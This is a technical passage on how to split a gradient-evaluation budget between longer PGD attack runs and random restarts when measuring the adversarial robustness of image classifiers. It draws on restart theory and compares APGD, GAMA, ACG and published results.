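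Differences between images also make the best run length depend on the budget, whereas for a single image it doesn't. In the example, with 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, 100-step runs do better than 20-step runs when more than about 21% of the images are like B. With 10,000, either length breaks almost every image like A, so the 100-step runs do better even if only one image in 30,000 is like B. When the budget is large, it is therefore better to use a split that gives every breakable image some chance of being broken.

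Runs can have different lengths, in which case an image survives with probability (1 − p(K₁)) × (1 − p(K₂)) × …, with one factor per run. Dividing the 1,000 evaluations equally between 25 runs of 20 steps and 5 runs of 100 steps breaks image A with probability 83.6% and image B with probability 96.9%. The average, 90.2%, is higher than for any single run length in the table. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) study the general problem of choosing one schedule for a set of problems whose run lengths follow different distributions.

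### The theory of restarts

Computer scientists have studied how long to run "Las Vegas" algorithms, which always give a correct answer when they finish but take a random amount of time. A PGD attack on a breakable image resembles one, because a success can be checked and the number of steps needed depends on the random start. The usual aim is to minimise the expected time until the first success.

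Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to restart after the same number of steps every time. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain why in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*. Because the distribution is already known, a failed run adds no information, so the problem after a failure is the same as before, and so is the best cutoff. Suppose an algorithm finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Restarting it every second gives an expected time of 100 seconds, while a single run would probably never end. If the running time is instead spread evenly over an interval, it is best never to restart.

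With cutoff K and no initialisation steps, the expected number of steps to success is

$$E(K) = \frac{K - \sum_{k<K} p(k)}{p(K)}$$

The numerator is the average length of a run, including those that succeed early, and 1/p(K) is the expected number of runs. Their product is at most K/p(K), which for image A is 500, 400, 556 and 1,000 steps at the four run lengths in the table.

The cutoff with the lowest expected time may not be the one most likely to succeed within a fixed budget. Suppose a run succeeds at step 10 with probability 6%, at step 100 with probability 44%, and otherwise never. Restarting every 10 steps takes 167 steps on average to succeed, and restarting every 100 takes 189. But with a budget of 1,000 steps, the probability that every run fails is 0.21% for 100 short runs and 0.10% for 10 long ones. Robust accuracy depends on success within the budget, so an evaluator should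 maximise the probability of that success and use expected time as a measure of running time.

A fixed budget also weakens the case for equal run lengths. Lorenz describes a condition for the best schedule, from earlier work by van Moorsel and Wolter, that the hazard at the cutoff be the same in every run. Equal lengths always satisfy this condition, but a split that satisfies it may be worse than all nearby splits. If the hazard is still rising at the cutoff, moving steps from one of the equal runs to another raises the chance of success.

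When the distribution is unknown, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman recommend run lengths in the sequence

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

multiplied by some basic unit. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length receives the same total number of steps. Whatever the best cutoff is, some length in the sequence is close to it and gets a fair share of the compute. The expected time is within a logarithmic factor of the best fixed cutoff's, and no other schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Ashur and Har-Peled add a simpler method with a similar guarantee, which is to draw each run's length t at random with probability proportional to 1/t². Parallel processors can do this without any coordination. Doubling the length after every failure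 might look like a natural alternative, but they show that it can be arbitrarily slower than the best policy, because it makes too few short runs.

Even with these guarantees, the success rate can be much lower than under another split. With a unit of 20 steps, a budget of 1,000 steps allows 16 runs of 20 steps, 7 of 40, 3 of 80 and 1 of 160. Only the 160-step run is long enough to break image B, so B breaks half the time, compared with 96.9% when the budget is divided equally between short and long runs. Image A breaks at least 79% of the time.

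*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compares the Luby sequence with the best cutoff on a different kind of search, in which a language model writes programs to control a simulated metal-rolling mill. The best cutoff ranged from 12 to 24 iterations, depending on how good the program had to be. In simulations based on 52 recorded runs, the Luby sequence with a unit of five iterations took 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff. With a unit of one, it took up to 2.8 times as many, because most of the budget went to runs of a single iteration. Very short runs would also be a problem in PGD, where a few steps may not be enough to cross the ε-ball.

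Jain and Vedam prove that no cutoff shorter than the whole budget is best for every distribution. If every run succeeds one step after the cutoff, restarting always fails and a single long run always succeeds. If a run succeeds exactly at the cutoff or not at all, restarting is better whenever the budget allows at least two runs. The same reasoning applies to any schedule whose longest run is shorter than the budget, since every success might require a longer run. Universal guarantees on expected time do not rule out this failure, because they allow the total time to grow until a run is long enough.

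### Where PGD departs from the theory

For a fixed image and network, runs from independently drawn starts are independent, and the success formula holds with the true pᵢ. But if nearly all starts lead to the same maximum of the loss, nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. The runs will then look strongly dependent to an evaluator who knows only the average success rate over the test set, because one failure makes the next more likely. Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered losses from 100,000 starts, which suggests that this can happen. Runs also stop being independent if the attack uses the results of earlier runs to choose later starts.

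*Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) explains how dependence between runs on the same problem can change the best cutoff, even when the overall distribution of run lengths stays the same. If every run independently takes either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability, the best policy is to restart after 10. But if half the problems always take 10 steps and the other half always take 100, restarting after 10 will never solve the harder half, so the best fixed policy is to let every run finish.

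In the second case, a failed run gives information about the problem. Suppose images like A and B are equally common in a test set. After 25 failed runs of 20 steps, the probability that an image is like B rises from 50% to 78%, which is a good reason to try longer runs. Kautz and colleagues note that the best policies for dependent runs generally use a series of different cutoffs. Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002) compute such policies in advance by dynamic programming in *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs*.

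Step sizes cause another difficulty because restart theory treats a short run as a long run stopped early. This is true of PGD with a constant step size, but in many versions the step sizes depend on K. Gowal and colleagues, for example, usually start with a step size of 0.1 and cut it tenfold after K/2 steps and again after 3K/4. At step 20, a 20-step run has a step size of 0.001, while a 100-step run is still using 0.1. The short run may find a mistake that the long run has not yet found, so the first 20 steps of a long run do not give p(20).

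The success formula still holds, provided the evaluator measures p(K) separately for each planned length. The Luby sequence also remains usable if each run's length is set before it starts. Its guarantee then requires longer runs to be at least as likely to succeed as shorter ones, which is plausible with well-chosen step sizes but not certain.

Two smaller differences matter for the budget. Restart theory assumes that starting again uses no steps, but a run with initialisation uses S steps each time. A PGD run with a constant step size can also fall into a cycle, after which its hazard is zero. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) therefore tests an attack that moves to a new start as soon as it detects a cycle.

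### Estimating p(K) from pilot runs

To choose a split in advance, an evaluator can estimate pᵢ(K) on a small sample of images. With a constant step size, one set of long pilot runs is enough. The evaluator records the step at which each run first succeeds and estimates pᵢ(K) as the share of runs on image i that succeeded by step K. If the step size depends on K, the evaluator needs separate pilot runs for each K. Each choice of initialisation also needs its own pilot runs.

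The evaluator can then resample the pilot runs to predict the result of any split. If s of the M pilot runs of a given length broke an image, the chance that R of them, drawn without replacement, all failed is

$$\hat{f}_i(R) = \binom{M - s}{R} \Big/ \binom{M}{R}$$

where the brackets count the ways to choose R runs. With 3 successes in 50 pilot runs, for example, the image would survive ten runs with an estimated probability of 50.4%. For R up to M this estimate is correct on average. Putting the estimated success rate of 0.06 into the formula (1 − p)ᴿ gives 53.9%, and that method tends to overestimate survival. Averaging the survival estimates over the sampled images predicts the robust accuracy for that split, and the evaluator picks the split with the lowest value.

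The success formula has to be applied to each image before averaging. In the two-image example, the average p for 20-step runs is 0.025. Putting this average into the formula predicts that 50 runs break 71.8% of the images, but the true figure is 46.2%. Wu and van Beek similarly point out in *On Portfolios for Backtracking Search in the Presence of Deadlines* that a summary of how often each search algorithm succeeds within a given time doesn't show whether the algorithms fail on the same problems. They instead simulate every candidate schedule for combining the algorithms on the recorded results of a training sample. Once they had those results, checking all the schedules for a ten-minute deadline took about nine seconds.

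Collecting the data takes most of the computation. If the pilot makes twice as many runs as the final test would at each of the four plain run lengths in the table, it takes at most 8,000 gradient evaluations per image, or 800,000 for 100 images. A full test of 10,000 images with a budget of 1,000 each could use ten million, so the pilot adds at most 8% to that.

Even then, rare successes are hard to measure. If 100 pilot runs all fail on an image, its p could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If p were 3%, fifty runs would break the image about 78% of the time, but the resampling estimate would be zero. Tjeng and colleagues recognised that estimating p for each image would need many starts. They wanted only the general relationship between p and the distance to the nearest mistake, so they made one run per image and averaged over groups of images at similar distances.

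The choice of images also adds uncertainty. In the two-image example, the preferred run length changes when the share of images like B passes 21%, and a sample of 100 images estimates a share of that size with a standard error of about four percentage points. A bootstrap can show whether this uncertainty changes which split is best. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the pilot images with replacement, resamples each image's runs in the same way, and records the best split each time. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, a bootstrap over runs showed that two runs of 10 iterations, the best allocation of 20 iterations in hindsight, were not reliably better than one run of 20.

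Jain and Vedam found something similar with AI agents. Restarting seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. None of their 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing was conclusive once they adjusted the confidence intervals for multiple comparisons. If a pilot leaves several splits equally plausible, the evaluator can divide the budget among different run lengths. Wu and van Beek break ties by choosing the schedule in the best-performing region that is farthest from any schedule that did worse.

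## How many steps one run can use well

Extra steps are worth their compute only while they keep causing new misclassifications at a reasonable rate. With ordinary PGD, that rate falls sharply after the first few steps. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tested 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with 7, 20 and 500 steps of PGD. Increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 to 6.0 points, while increasing them from 20 to 500 lowered it by 0.01 to 0.85 points.

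The table gives robust accuracy for four of these models. The last column shows results for GAMA, the paper's own attack, which changes the loss. TRADES is a kind of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images, and "free" adversarial training saves compute by using each gradient twice.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | GAMA, 100 steps |
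|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34 | 84.92% | 58.09% | 55.79% | 55.56% | 53.29% |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 82.67% | 50.38% | 47.35% | 46.96% | 44.94% |
| Free training, ResNet-18 | 71.77% | 44.96% | 43.53% | 43.52% | 40.34% |
| Single-step training, ResNet-18 | 89.24% | 41.02% | 35.02% | 34.17% | 33.87% |

If the three PGD tests on the TRADES model were stages of one long run, the first 7 steps would have broken about 380 of the 10,000 images per step, and the next 13 about 18 per step. The last 480 steps would have broken 23 images in total, using roughly 116,000 gradient evaluations for each one.

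PGD reaches this plateau while there are still images that a different attack can break. On all 12 models, GAMA broke more images in 100 steps than PGD did in 500, by 0.3 to 5.3 points.

### Why the loss levels off

With a fixed step size, PGD tends to overshoot. Suppose a pixel value may change by up to 8 brightness levels, the loss is highest at a change of +5, and the step size α is 2 levels. Starting from 0, the change goes to +2, +4 and +6, then alternates between +4 and +6. If the loss keeps rising past +8, the projection holds the change at +8. In a real network, the best setting for each pixel value also depends on the others, so values that keep switching alter the gradients for the others. The loss ends up fluctuating somewhat below its peak, and a larger α generally leaves it further below.

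*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* documents this bouncing on 12 robust models, using a fixed step size of ε/4. On images the attack could not break, runs often ended up alternating between two points on the surface of the ε-ball or repeating a longer loop. None of the observed loops lay in the interior. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to exactly the same point will repeat itself forever. On eight of the 12 models, the median unbroken image entered a loop within 33 to 88 steps.

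A run can also stop making progress without looping. On two of the CIFAR-100 models, the runs on most unbroken images never entered a loop in 1,000 steps, yet the second 500 steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.09 points on one model and 0.08 on the other.

Most successes come very early. On every model, the median image that the attack broke took two or three steps. The means were higher, at three to eight, because a few images took far longer. In the 1,000-step test of a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, 99.8% of the gradient evaluations went to images that the attack never broke.

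In 2026, Durgule found that the average loss on small clothing-image classifiers levelled off within 20 steps of size ε/4 at both values of ε tested. This is plausible in such a setting, since eight steps of this size are enough to cross the ε-ball. But a flat average can hide slow progress on individual images, and on one of the adversarially trained models, the attack needed many steps to succeed on some images. The runs stopped at 20 steps, so the flat curve is only indirect evidence that a longer attack would have succeeded on few more images.

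A little evidence comes from outside image classification. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the number of steps in CAPGD, a gradient attack on models that classify rows of a table, made little difference against ordinary models. It seemed to matter more against foundation models, which are pretrained for use on many tables. Both results come from a combined attack that also includes a gradient-free search, which may hide some of the effect of extra gradient steps.

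### Step size and step count go together

An image has thousands of pixel values, so a random start will put some of them close to the wrong edge of the ball. To be able to correct all of them, a run with a fixed step size must satisfy

$$K \times \alpha \ge 2\epsilon$$

The table applies this to the seven step sizes that Croce and Hein tried with PGD.

| Step size α | Steps to cross the ball | Movement per step at ε = 8/255, in brightness levels |
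|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 1 | 16 |
| ε | 2 | 8 |
| ε/2 | 4 | 4 |
| ε/4 | 8 | 2 |
| ε/10 | 20 | 0.8 |
| ε/25 | 50 | 0.32 |
| ε/100 | 200 | 0.08 |

With α = ε/100, a 20-step run can move each value by at most a fifth of ε, so it searches only a small region around its starting point. With α = ε/10, the run needs all 20 steps to cross the ball, so it has none left to correct steps in the wrong direction. With α = ε/4, it can cross the ball in 8 steps and has 12 left for corrections.

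At the other extreme, a step of 2ε moves every value with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its allowed range. Plain PGD then jumps between corners of the box and cannot settle anywhere else.

In runs of 100 steps, moderate step sizes do about equally well. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, five runs of plain PGD left robust accuracy at 44.93% with α = ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one, lowered the 2ε figure to 44.99%. Momentum stops pixel values from jumping between the edges of their allowed range, so large steps weaken the attack less.

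Croce and Hein found that making α tiny keeps the loss rising for longer but does not improve the attack's final result. A more promising approach is to start with large steps and shrink them during the run. With a fixed schedule, like the one Gowal and colleagues use, the evaluator still has to choose the first step size and when to cut it.

### How APGD divides a run

APGD makes those choices itself, and the number of steps K is the only setting left to the evaluator. It works as follows.

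1. The step size η starts at 2ε, and the first step is an ordinary PGD step.

2. Every later step adds momentum. The attack first computes where an ordinary step would lead, then moves three-quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \hat{L}(f(x^{(k)}), y))\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

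3. The attack keeps a record of the point with the highest loss so far.

4. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. Their positions are fractions of K, starting with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and continuing with

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

5. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

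6. Whenever it halves the step size, it goes back to the best point so far and continues from there.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size past the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128.

In a run of 20 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 5, 9, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 and 20. From step 9 onwards, a single step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size at the next checkpoint. In short runs, the rule therefore bases each decision on far fewer steps.

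### Exploration and refinement in one run

APGD's large early steps move the image across much of the ball, and its small later steps climb to a local maximum of the loss near the best point found. Because the run returns to that best point, the first phase acts as a search for a good starting point. Croce and Hein justify the long first phase by the success of random restarts, which shows that searching the whole ball is useful. A single APGD run therefore does some of the searching that would otherwise require restarts.

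A single run can miss a misclassified point because every point in the run follows from one start, and the attack carries only the best point forward. That point may have a high loss and still be classified correctly, while the model misclassifies another point in the ball where the loss is lower.

Because the checkpoints scale with K, a run planned for 1,000 steps keeps its step size of 2ε until at least step 220, long after a 100-step run has finished. Croce and Hein saw this effect in their tests, where the loss rose more slowly at first with a larger budget but ended higher. Stopping a long APGD run early therefore wastes much of its exploration, so an evaluator should choose K before starting.

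### APGD against PGD

Croce and Hein first compared PGD and APGD on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images each. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of the seven step sizes in the table above, and ran APGD separately with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did after the same number of steps, and it almost always reduced the model's robust accuracy further. PGD's loss levelled off below APGD's at all seven step sizes. PGD without momentum did even worse on MNIST.

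The second comparison covered 43 models and gave every attack five runs of 100 steps. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD setting that was most often the best (momentum with a step size of ε/4) and 54.00% under APGD. With the margin loss, the averages were 50.42% and 49.46%, respectively.

A few models account for most of the 0.84-point average gap on cross-entropy, and the median gap was only about 0.25 points. One defence, on which APGD lowered robust accuracy from 13.33% to 4.48%, contributes almost a quarter of the average gap. So on a typical adversarially trained model, APGD's main advantage over well-tuned PGD is that it needs no tuning.

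On five of the 11 models where some version of PGD beat APGD with cross-entropy, the margin was less than 0.1 points. On the other six, the margin was between 2.2 and 6.8 points, and plain PGD with a step size of 2ε won each time, although that step size is a poor choice for most models. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that gradient steps become unreliable, and that PGD with huge steps works better because it behaves like an informed random search.

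Even the winning attack missed most of the vulnerability in such cases. On one of the six models, it left robust accuracy at 62.52%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. If a step size of 2ε works clearly better than smaller ones, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking and change the loss or the kind of attack.

*Stop Walking in Circles!* reports the opposite result. On five of seven CIFAR models, five 100-step runs of APGD broke fewer images than a single 500-step run of PGD, with gaps of up to 11 points. These APGD figures look unreliable. For one of the models, a WideResNet-28-10, the paper reports 69.35% robust accuracy under APGD, but Croce and Hein measured 61.47% on the same model with the same loss, number of runs and number of steps. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, also ran APGD on that model,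 using the margin loss, and got 60.41%, very close to Croce and Hein's 60.48% for the same loss. An error in how *Stop Walking in Circles!* set up APGD seems more likely than a real weakness in the attack.

### Changing the loss during the run

GAMA, the attack in the last column of the first table, starts from a random corner of the box and changes its loss as the run goes on. If f(x) now stands for the network's output probabilities, the loss at a perturbed image x′ is

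$$\hat{L} = -f_y(x') + \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x') + \lambda\, \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The first two terms are the margin loss, computed on probabilities. The third increases with any change in the outputs, whichever class gains. In a 100-step attack, its weight λ falls steadily to zero, so the early steps optimize a smoother loss and the late steps serve mainly to change the label. This is meant to keep the first few gradients from steering the run toward a wrong class that it cannot reach within the ball.

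Sriramanan and colleagues paired this loss with two optimisers. One is PGD with a shrinking step size. The other is the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves the perturbation δ a fraction γ of the way towards the corner of the box that the gradient points to:

$$\delta \leftarrow (1 - \gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \hat{L})$$

Frank-Wolfe moves fast at first and never leaves the ball. With γ = 0.5, three steps towards the same corner cover seven-eighths of the distance. Sriramanan and colleagues found that Frank-Wolfe gives the stronger attack at 10 steps and recommend it for adversarial training, where each image gets only a few steps. They recommend PGD for robustness tests with 100 steps, but the choice hardly matters at that length. On ten models, the two were never more than 0.11 points apart, and PGD was ahead on seven.

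Changing the loss had a much larger effect. One 100-step run of GAMA with PGD broke more images than five 100-step runs of untargeted APGD on all ten models, by 0.75 to 2.8 points. APGD used the DLR loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. The two attacks also differ in starting point and step sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Aiming APGD at nine wrong classes in turn closes the gap, reaching 53.10% on the TRADES model against 53.29% for one GAMA run, but it takes up to nine times as many steps.

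### Changing the direction during the run

The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack, or ACG, keeps APGD's step-size rule and changes the direction of each step. Conjugate gradient methods come from the solution of linear equations. They combine the current gradient g with the previous search direction s:

$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(s^{(k)})\big)$$

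The weight β depends on how much the gradient has changed since the last step:

$$\beta^{(k)} = \frac{\langle -g^{(k)},\, u \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)},\, u \rangle}, \qquad u = g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)}$$

Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG on 64 robust models with the margin loss. One 100-step run of ACG matched or beat five 100-step runs of APGD on about three-quarters of the models. A step took almost the same time in both attacks. The differences in robust accuracy were usually well under a percentage point. The largest was on a WideResNet-28-4, where robust accuracy was 46.60% after one ACG run and 50.33% after five APGD runs.

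APGD's success rate nearly levelled off early in the run, while ACG's was still rising at step 100. Yamamura and colleagues traced part of the difference to projection, which undoes much of APGD's movement by pushing the image back close to where it was. They also found that the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once during the run on 42.47% of images under ACG, but on only 1.36% under APGD. On 96% of the images that ACG broke and APGD did not, the two attacks ended with different wrong classes scoring highest. APGD's large first steps therefore explore the ball but don't try a wide range of wrong classes, which leaves room for restarts or targeted runs to break more images.

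In an experiment on the WideResNet-28-4, nearly all of ACG's advantage over APGD came from the first phase of the run, before the step size had shrunk from 2ε. With five restarts, APGD succeeded on 49.67% of images and ACG on 55.77%. Using conjugate directions only while the step size was still 2ε, and ordinary gradients afterwards, also gave 55.77%. Using ordinary gradients first and conjugate directions afterwards gave 50.85%.

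In ACG, the weight β sometimes reached about 500, which made the new direction almost a copy of the old one. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* with ReACG, which scales such values down. ReACG also moves the checkpoints, so that the first comes after 43% of the run instead of 22%. In 100-step runs with the margin loss, it did better than both APGD and ACG on 25 of 30 models.

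Moving the checkpoints from APGD's positions changed robust accuracy by at most about 0.2 points on the five models used for tuning. The best attack depended on the length of the run on CIFAR models, where ReACG was typically stronger up to 200 steps and ACG from 400. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every length from 50 to 1,000 steps. Random restarts still broke more images with either attack.

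ACG and ReACG use no random numbers after the starting point, and ACG's first run starts from the centre of the allowed set, so that run gives the same result every time. The WITCHcraft attack instead draws its step sizes at random, also to avoid restarts.

### Is the advice to use 1,000 steps still sound?

*Stop Walking in Circles!* describes 1,000 or more steps as the long-standing recommendation for PGD, and traces it to Athalye, Carlini and their colleagues. That recommendation is hard to justify as a default for PGD with a fixed step size. On the seven CIFAR models that the paper tested at both lengths, increasing the run from 500 to 1,000 steps broke 18 more images out of 70,000. Without early stopping, the extra steps required about 17.6 million gradient evaluations, or nearly a million per additional image. Those models were all publicly available robust classifiers, so the figures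 are weak evidence about a new defence with unusual gradients.

Long runs make more sense for attacks that set their step sizes according to K. APGD reached its highest loss with 1,000 steps, and conjugate-gradient attacks can also benefit from several hundred. But nearly all the large comparisons of these attacks used 100 steps per run. At that length the attacks already do better than much longer runs of ordinary PGD, so 100 is a reasonable default for them. For PGD with a step size of ε/4, most of the benefit comes in the first 20 steps.

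The advice is still useful as a check, because a long run on a small sample takes little compute. Running 1,000 steps on 100 images takes at most 100,000 gradient evaluations, a tenth of the maximum for one 100-step run on 10,000 images. A sample that small will miss a difference of a few tenths of a point, but it should show whether the step size is too small to cross the ball or the attack needs hundreds of steps to make progress on that model.

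## What random restarts add, and on which models

A restart changes only the attack's starting point, so it can help only on images where the starting point determines whether a run succeeds. Such images are a small minority in tests of most adversarially trained models, but they are common on some models whose training distorts the loss.

### What a uniform random start changes

To draw a uniform random start, the evaluator changes each pixel value by an independent random amount between −ε and +ε. Two such starts are far apart in pixel terms, differing on average by two-thirds of ε in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values.

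The model's outputs differ much less. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, with gradient g. A random change δ alters the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, in which positive and negative terms mostly cancel, while an attack that moves every value in the right direction makes all the terms positive. If the entries of g are equal in size, the typical effect of the random start, relative to that of the full attack, is

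$$\frac{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2 / \sqrt{3}}{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3d}} = \frac{1}{96} \quad \text{for } d = 3{,}072$$

A random start changes the loss by only about 1% as much as the attack can, and nearly all random starts produce similar model outputs. If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and every run with enough steps would end at the same corner of the box. Restarts can make a difference only because the loss is nonlinear, so runs from different starts follow different gradients.

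### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but at much lower values on the adversarially trained ones.

The runs ended at different points. These points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions. Along a straight line from one end point to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. PGD therefore found many separate peaks of similar height. One possible reason is that the loss depends mainly on a few patterns of pixel changes, which every run finds, while the other values depend on the path each run takes.

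Yet on the adversarially trained MNIST model, 20 runs of 40 steps broke an additional 2.8% of the test images beyond those broken by a single 40-step run, presumably images that the network barely classified correctly. If only those 2.8% are sensitive to restarts, a random sample of five images has an 87% chance of containing none of them. The 100,000 starts therefore show how a typical image behaves but may miss the unusual images on which restarts help.

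### Restarts compared with longer runs

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, come close to directly comparing restarts with steps. They attacked the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had released, with ε = 0.031. Robust accuracy was 47.04% after one run of 20 steps, 45.29% after one run of 100 steps, and 45.21% after ten runs of 20 steps. The ten short runs lowered accuracy by 0.08 points more than the long run, but they used up to 200 gradient evaluations per image instead of 100.

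Five runs of 20 steps, which would use the same budget as the 100-step run, were not tested. Each extra run is expected to help less than the one before, so the first four should provide at least four-ninths of the 1.83 points that nine provided. If the measured figures are taken as expected values, five runs would leave robust accuracy between 45.21% and 46.23%, which is anywhere from 0.08 points lower to 0.94 points higher than with the 100-step run.

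The advantage of the long run may be smaller than this suggests. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps for a network of the same kind, more than a point below the 47.04% in *WITCHcraft*. The two tests may have used different copies of the network or different settings. If accuracy after 20 steps is really 45.8%, the other 80 steps lower it by about half a point.

Randomness inside a run can replace some restarts. Chiang and colleagues' attack multiplies each pixel's step by a random factor, redrawn at every step, while keeping the average step size unchanged. One 100-step run reduced accuracy to 45.20%, matching the ten restarts with half the computation. On the MNIST model, 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 91.68%, compared with 91.91% for 500 steps of ordinary PGD.

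*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares one long run with ten runs of 100 steps, both with a total budget of 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. The attacked model was a ResNet-18 trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Dataset | 1 run of 100 steps | 1 run of 1,000 steps | 10 runs of 100 steps |
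|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.92% | 53.87% | 53.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.28% | 31.24% | 31.11% |

For this model and this loss, ten times the compute made almost no difference, whether it went to restarts or to one long run. Restarts succeeded on 13 more images in 10,000 on CIFAR-100, and the long run succeeded on five more on CIFAR-10. These differences are too small to favour either split.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of restarts in more detail. Their model was a WideResNet-28-10 that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images without human labels. They tuned PGD against it in two stages. In the first, they made five runs at every combination of three run lengths and three step sizes, with these results:

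| Steps per run | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

They then varied the number of runs from 2 to 20, with the step size fixed at 0.01 (about a third of ε) and each run fixed at 40 steps. Sorting the results from both stages by maximum compute gives a rough comparison of ways to split the budget.

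| Split, step size 0.01 | Most gradient evaluations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 runs of 40 steps | 80 | 62.7% |
| 5 runs of 20 steps | 100 | 62.9% |
| 5 runs of 40 steps | 200 | 62.5% |
| 5 runs of 60 steps | 300 | 62.5% |
| 8 runs of 40 steps | 320 | 62.4% |
| 20 runs of 40 steps | 800 | 62.3% |

Two runs of 40 steps broke slightly more images than five runs of 20 steps, with fewer steps in total. At around 300 gradient evaluations, 40-step and 60-step runs broke almost the same number of images. Repeating the same attack changed the result by about 0.05 points, and the table rounds to a tenth of a point, so differences of 0.1 mean little.

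Going from 5 to 20 runs lowered robust accuracy by about 0.2 points. It required at most 600 more gradient evaluations on each surviving image, or very roughly 190,000 for each additional image broken. This is in the same range as the 116,000 for the last 480 PGD steps on the TRADES model in the previous section. On models like these, once returns diminish, extra restarts and extra steps take a similar number of gradient evaluations to break another image.

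Using far more restarts may still break more images. Carmon and colleagues cite a result for another CIFAR-10 model, which was first adversarially trained on a larger dataset. Its accuracy was 57.4% under ordinary attacks and 52.9% under an attack with 1,000 restarts. The second figure comes from only a tenth of the test set, so sampling error could account for a point or two of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that, for some adversarially trained models, a noticeable share of images can be broken, but only very rarely on any one run.

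### Models on which the start matters a great deal

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found models on which restarts completely changed the result. They tested several low-compute defences that regularise the logits. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of unperturbed images, adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and its perturbed copy, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

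The experiments on each dataset began with one PGD run at default settings, followed by a search over step sizes and step counts, and then many runs of the tuned attack from random starts. The tuned runs had 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the other two datasets. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset. Its last column takes the images that survived one tuned run and gives the share that the extra runs broke.

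| Dataset and training | 1 run, default | 1 run, tuned | Many runs, tuned | Survivors broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, 10,000 runs** | | | | |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 86% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 87% |
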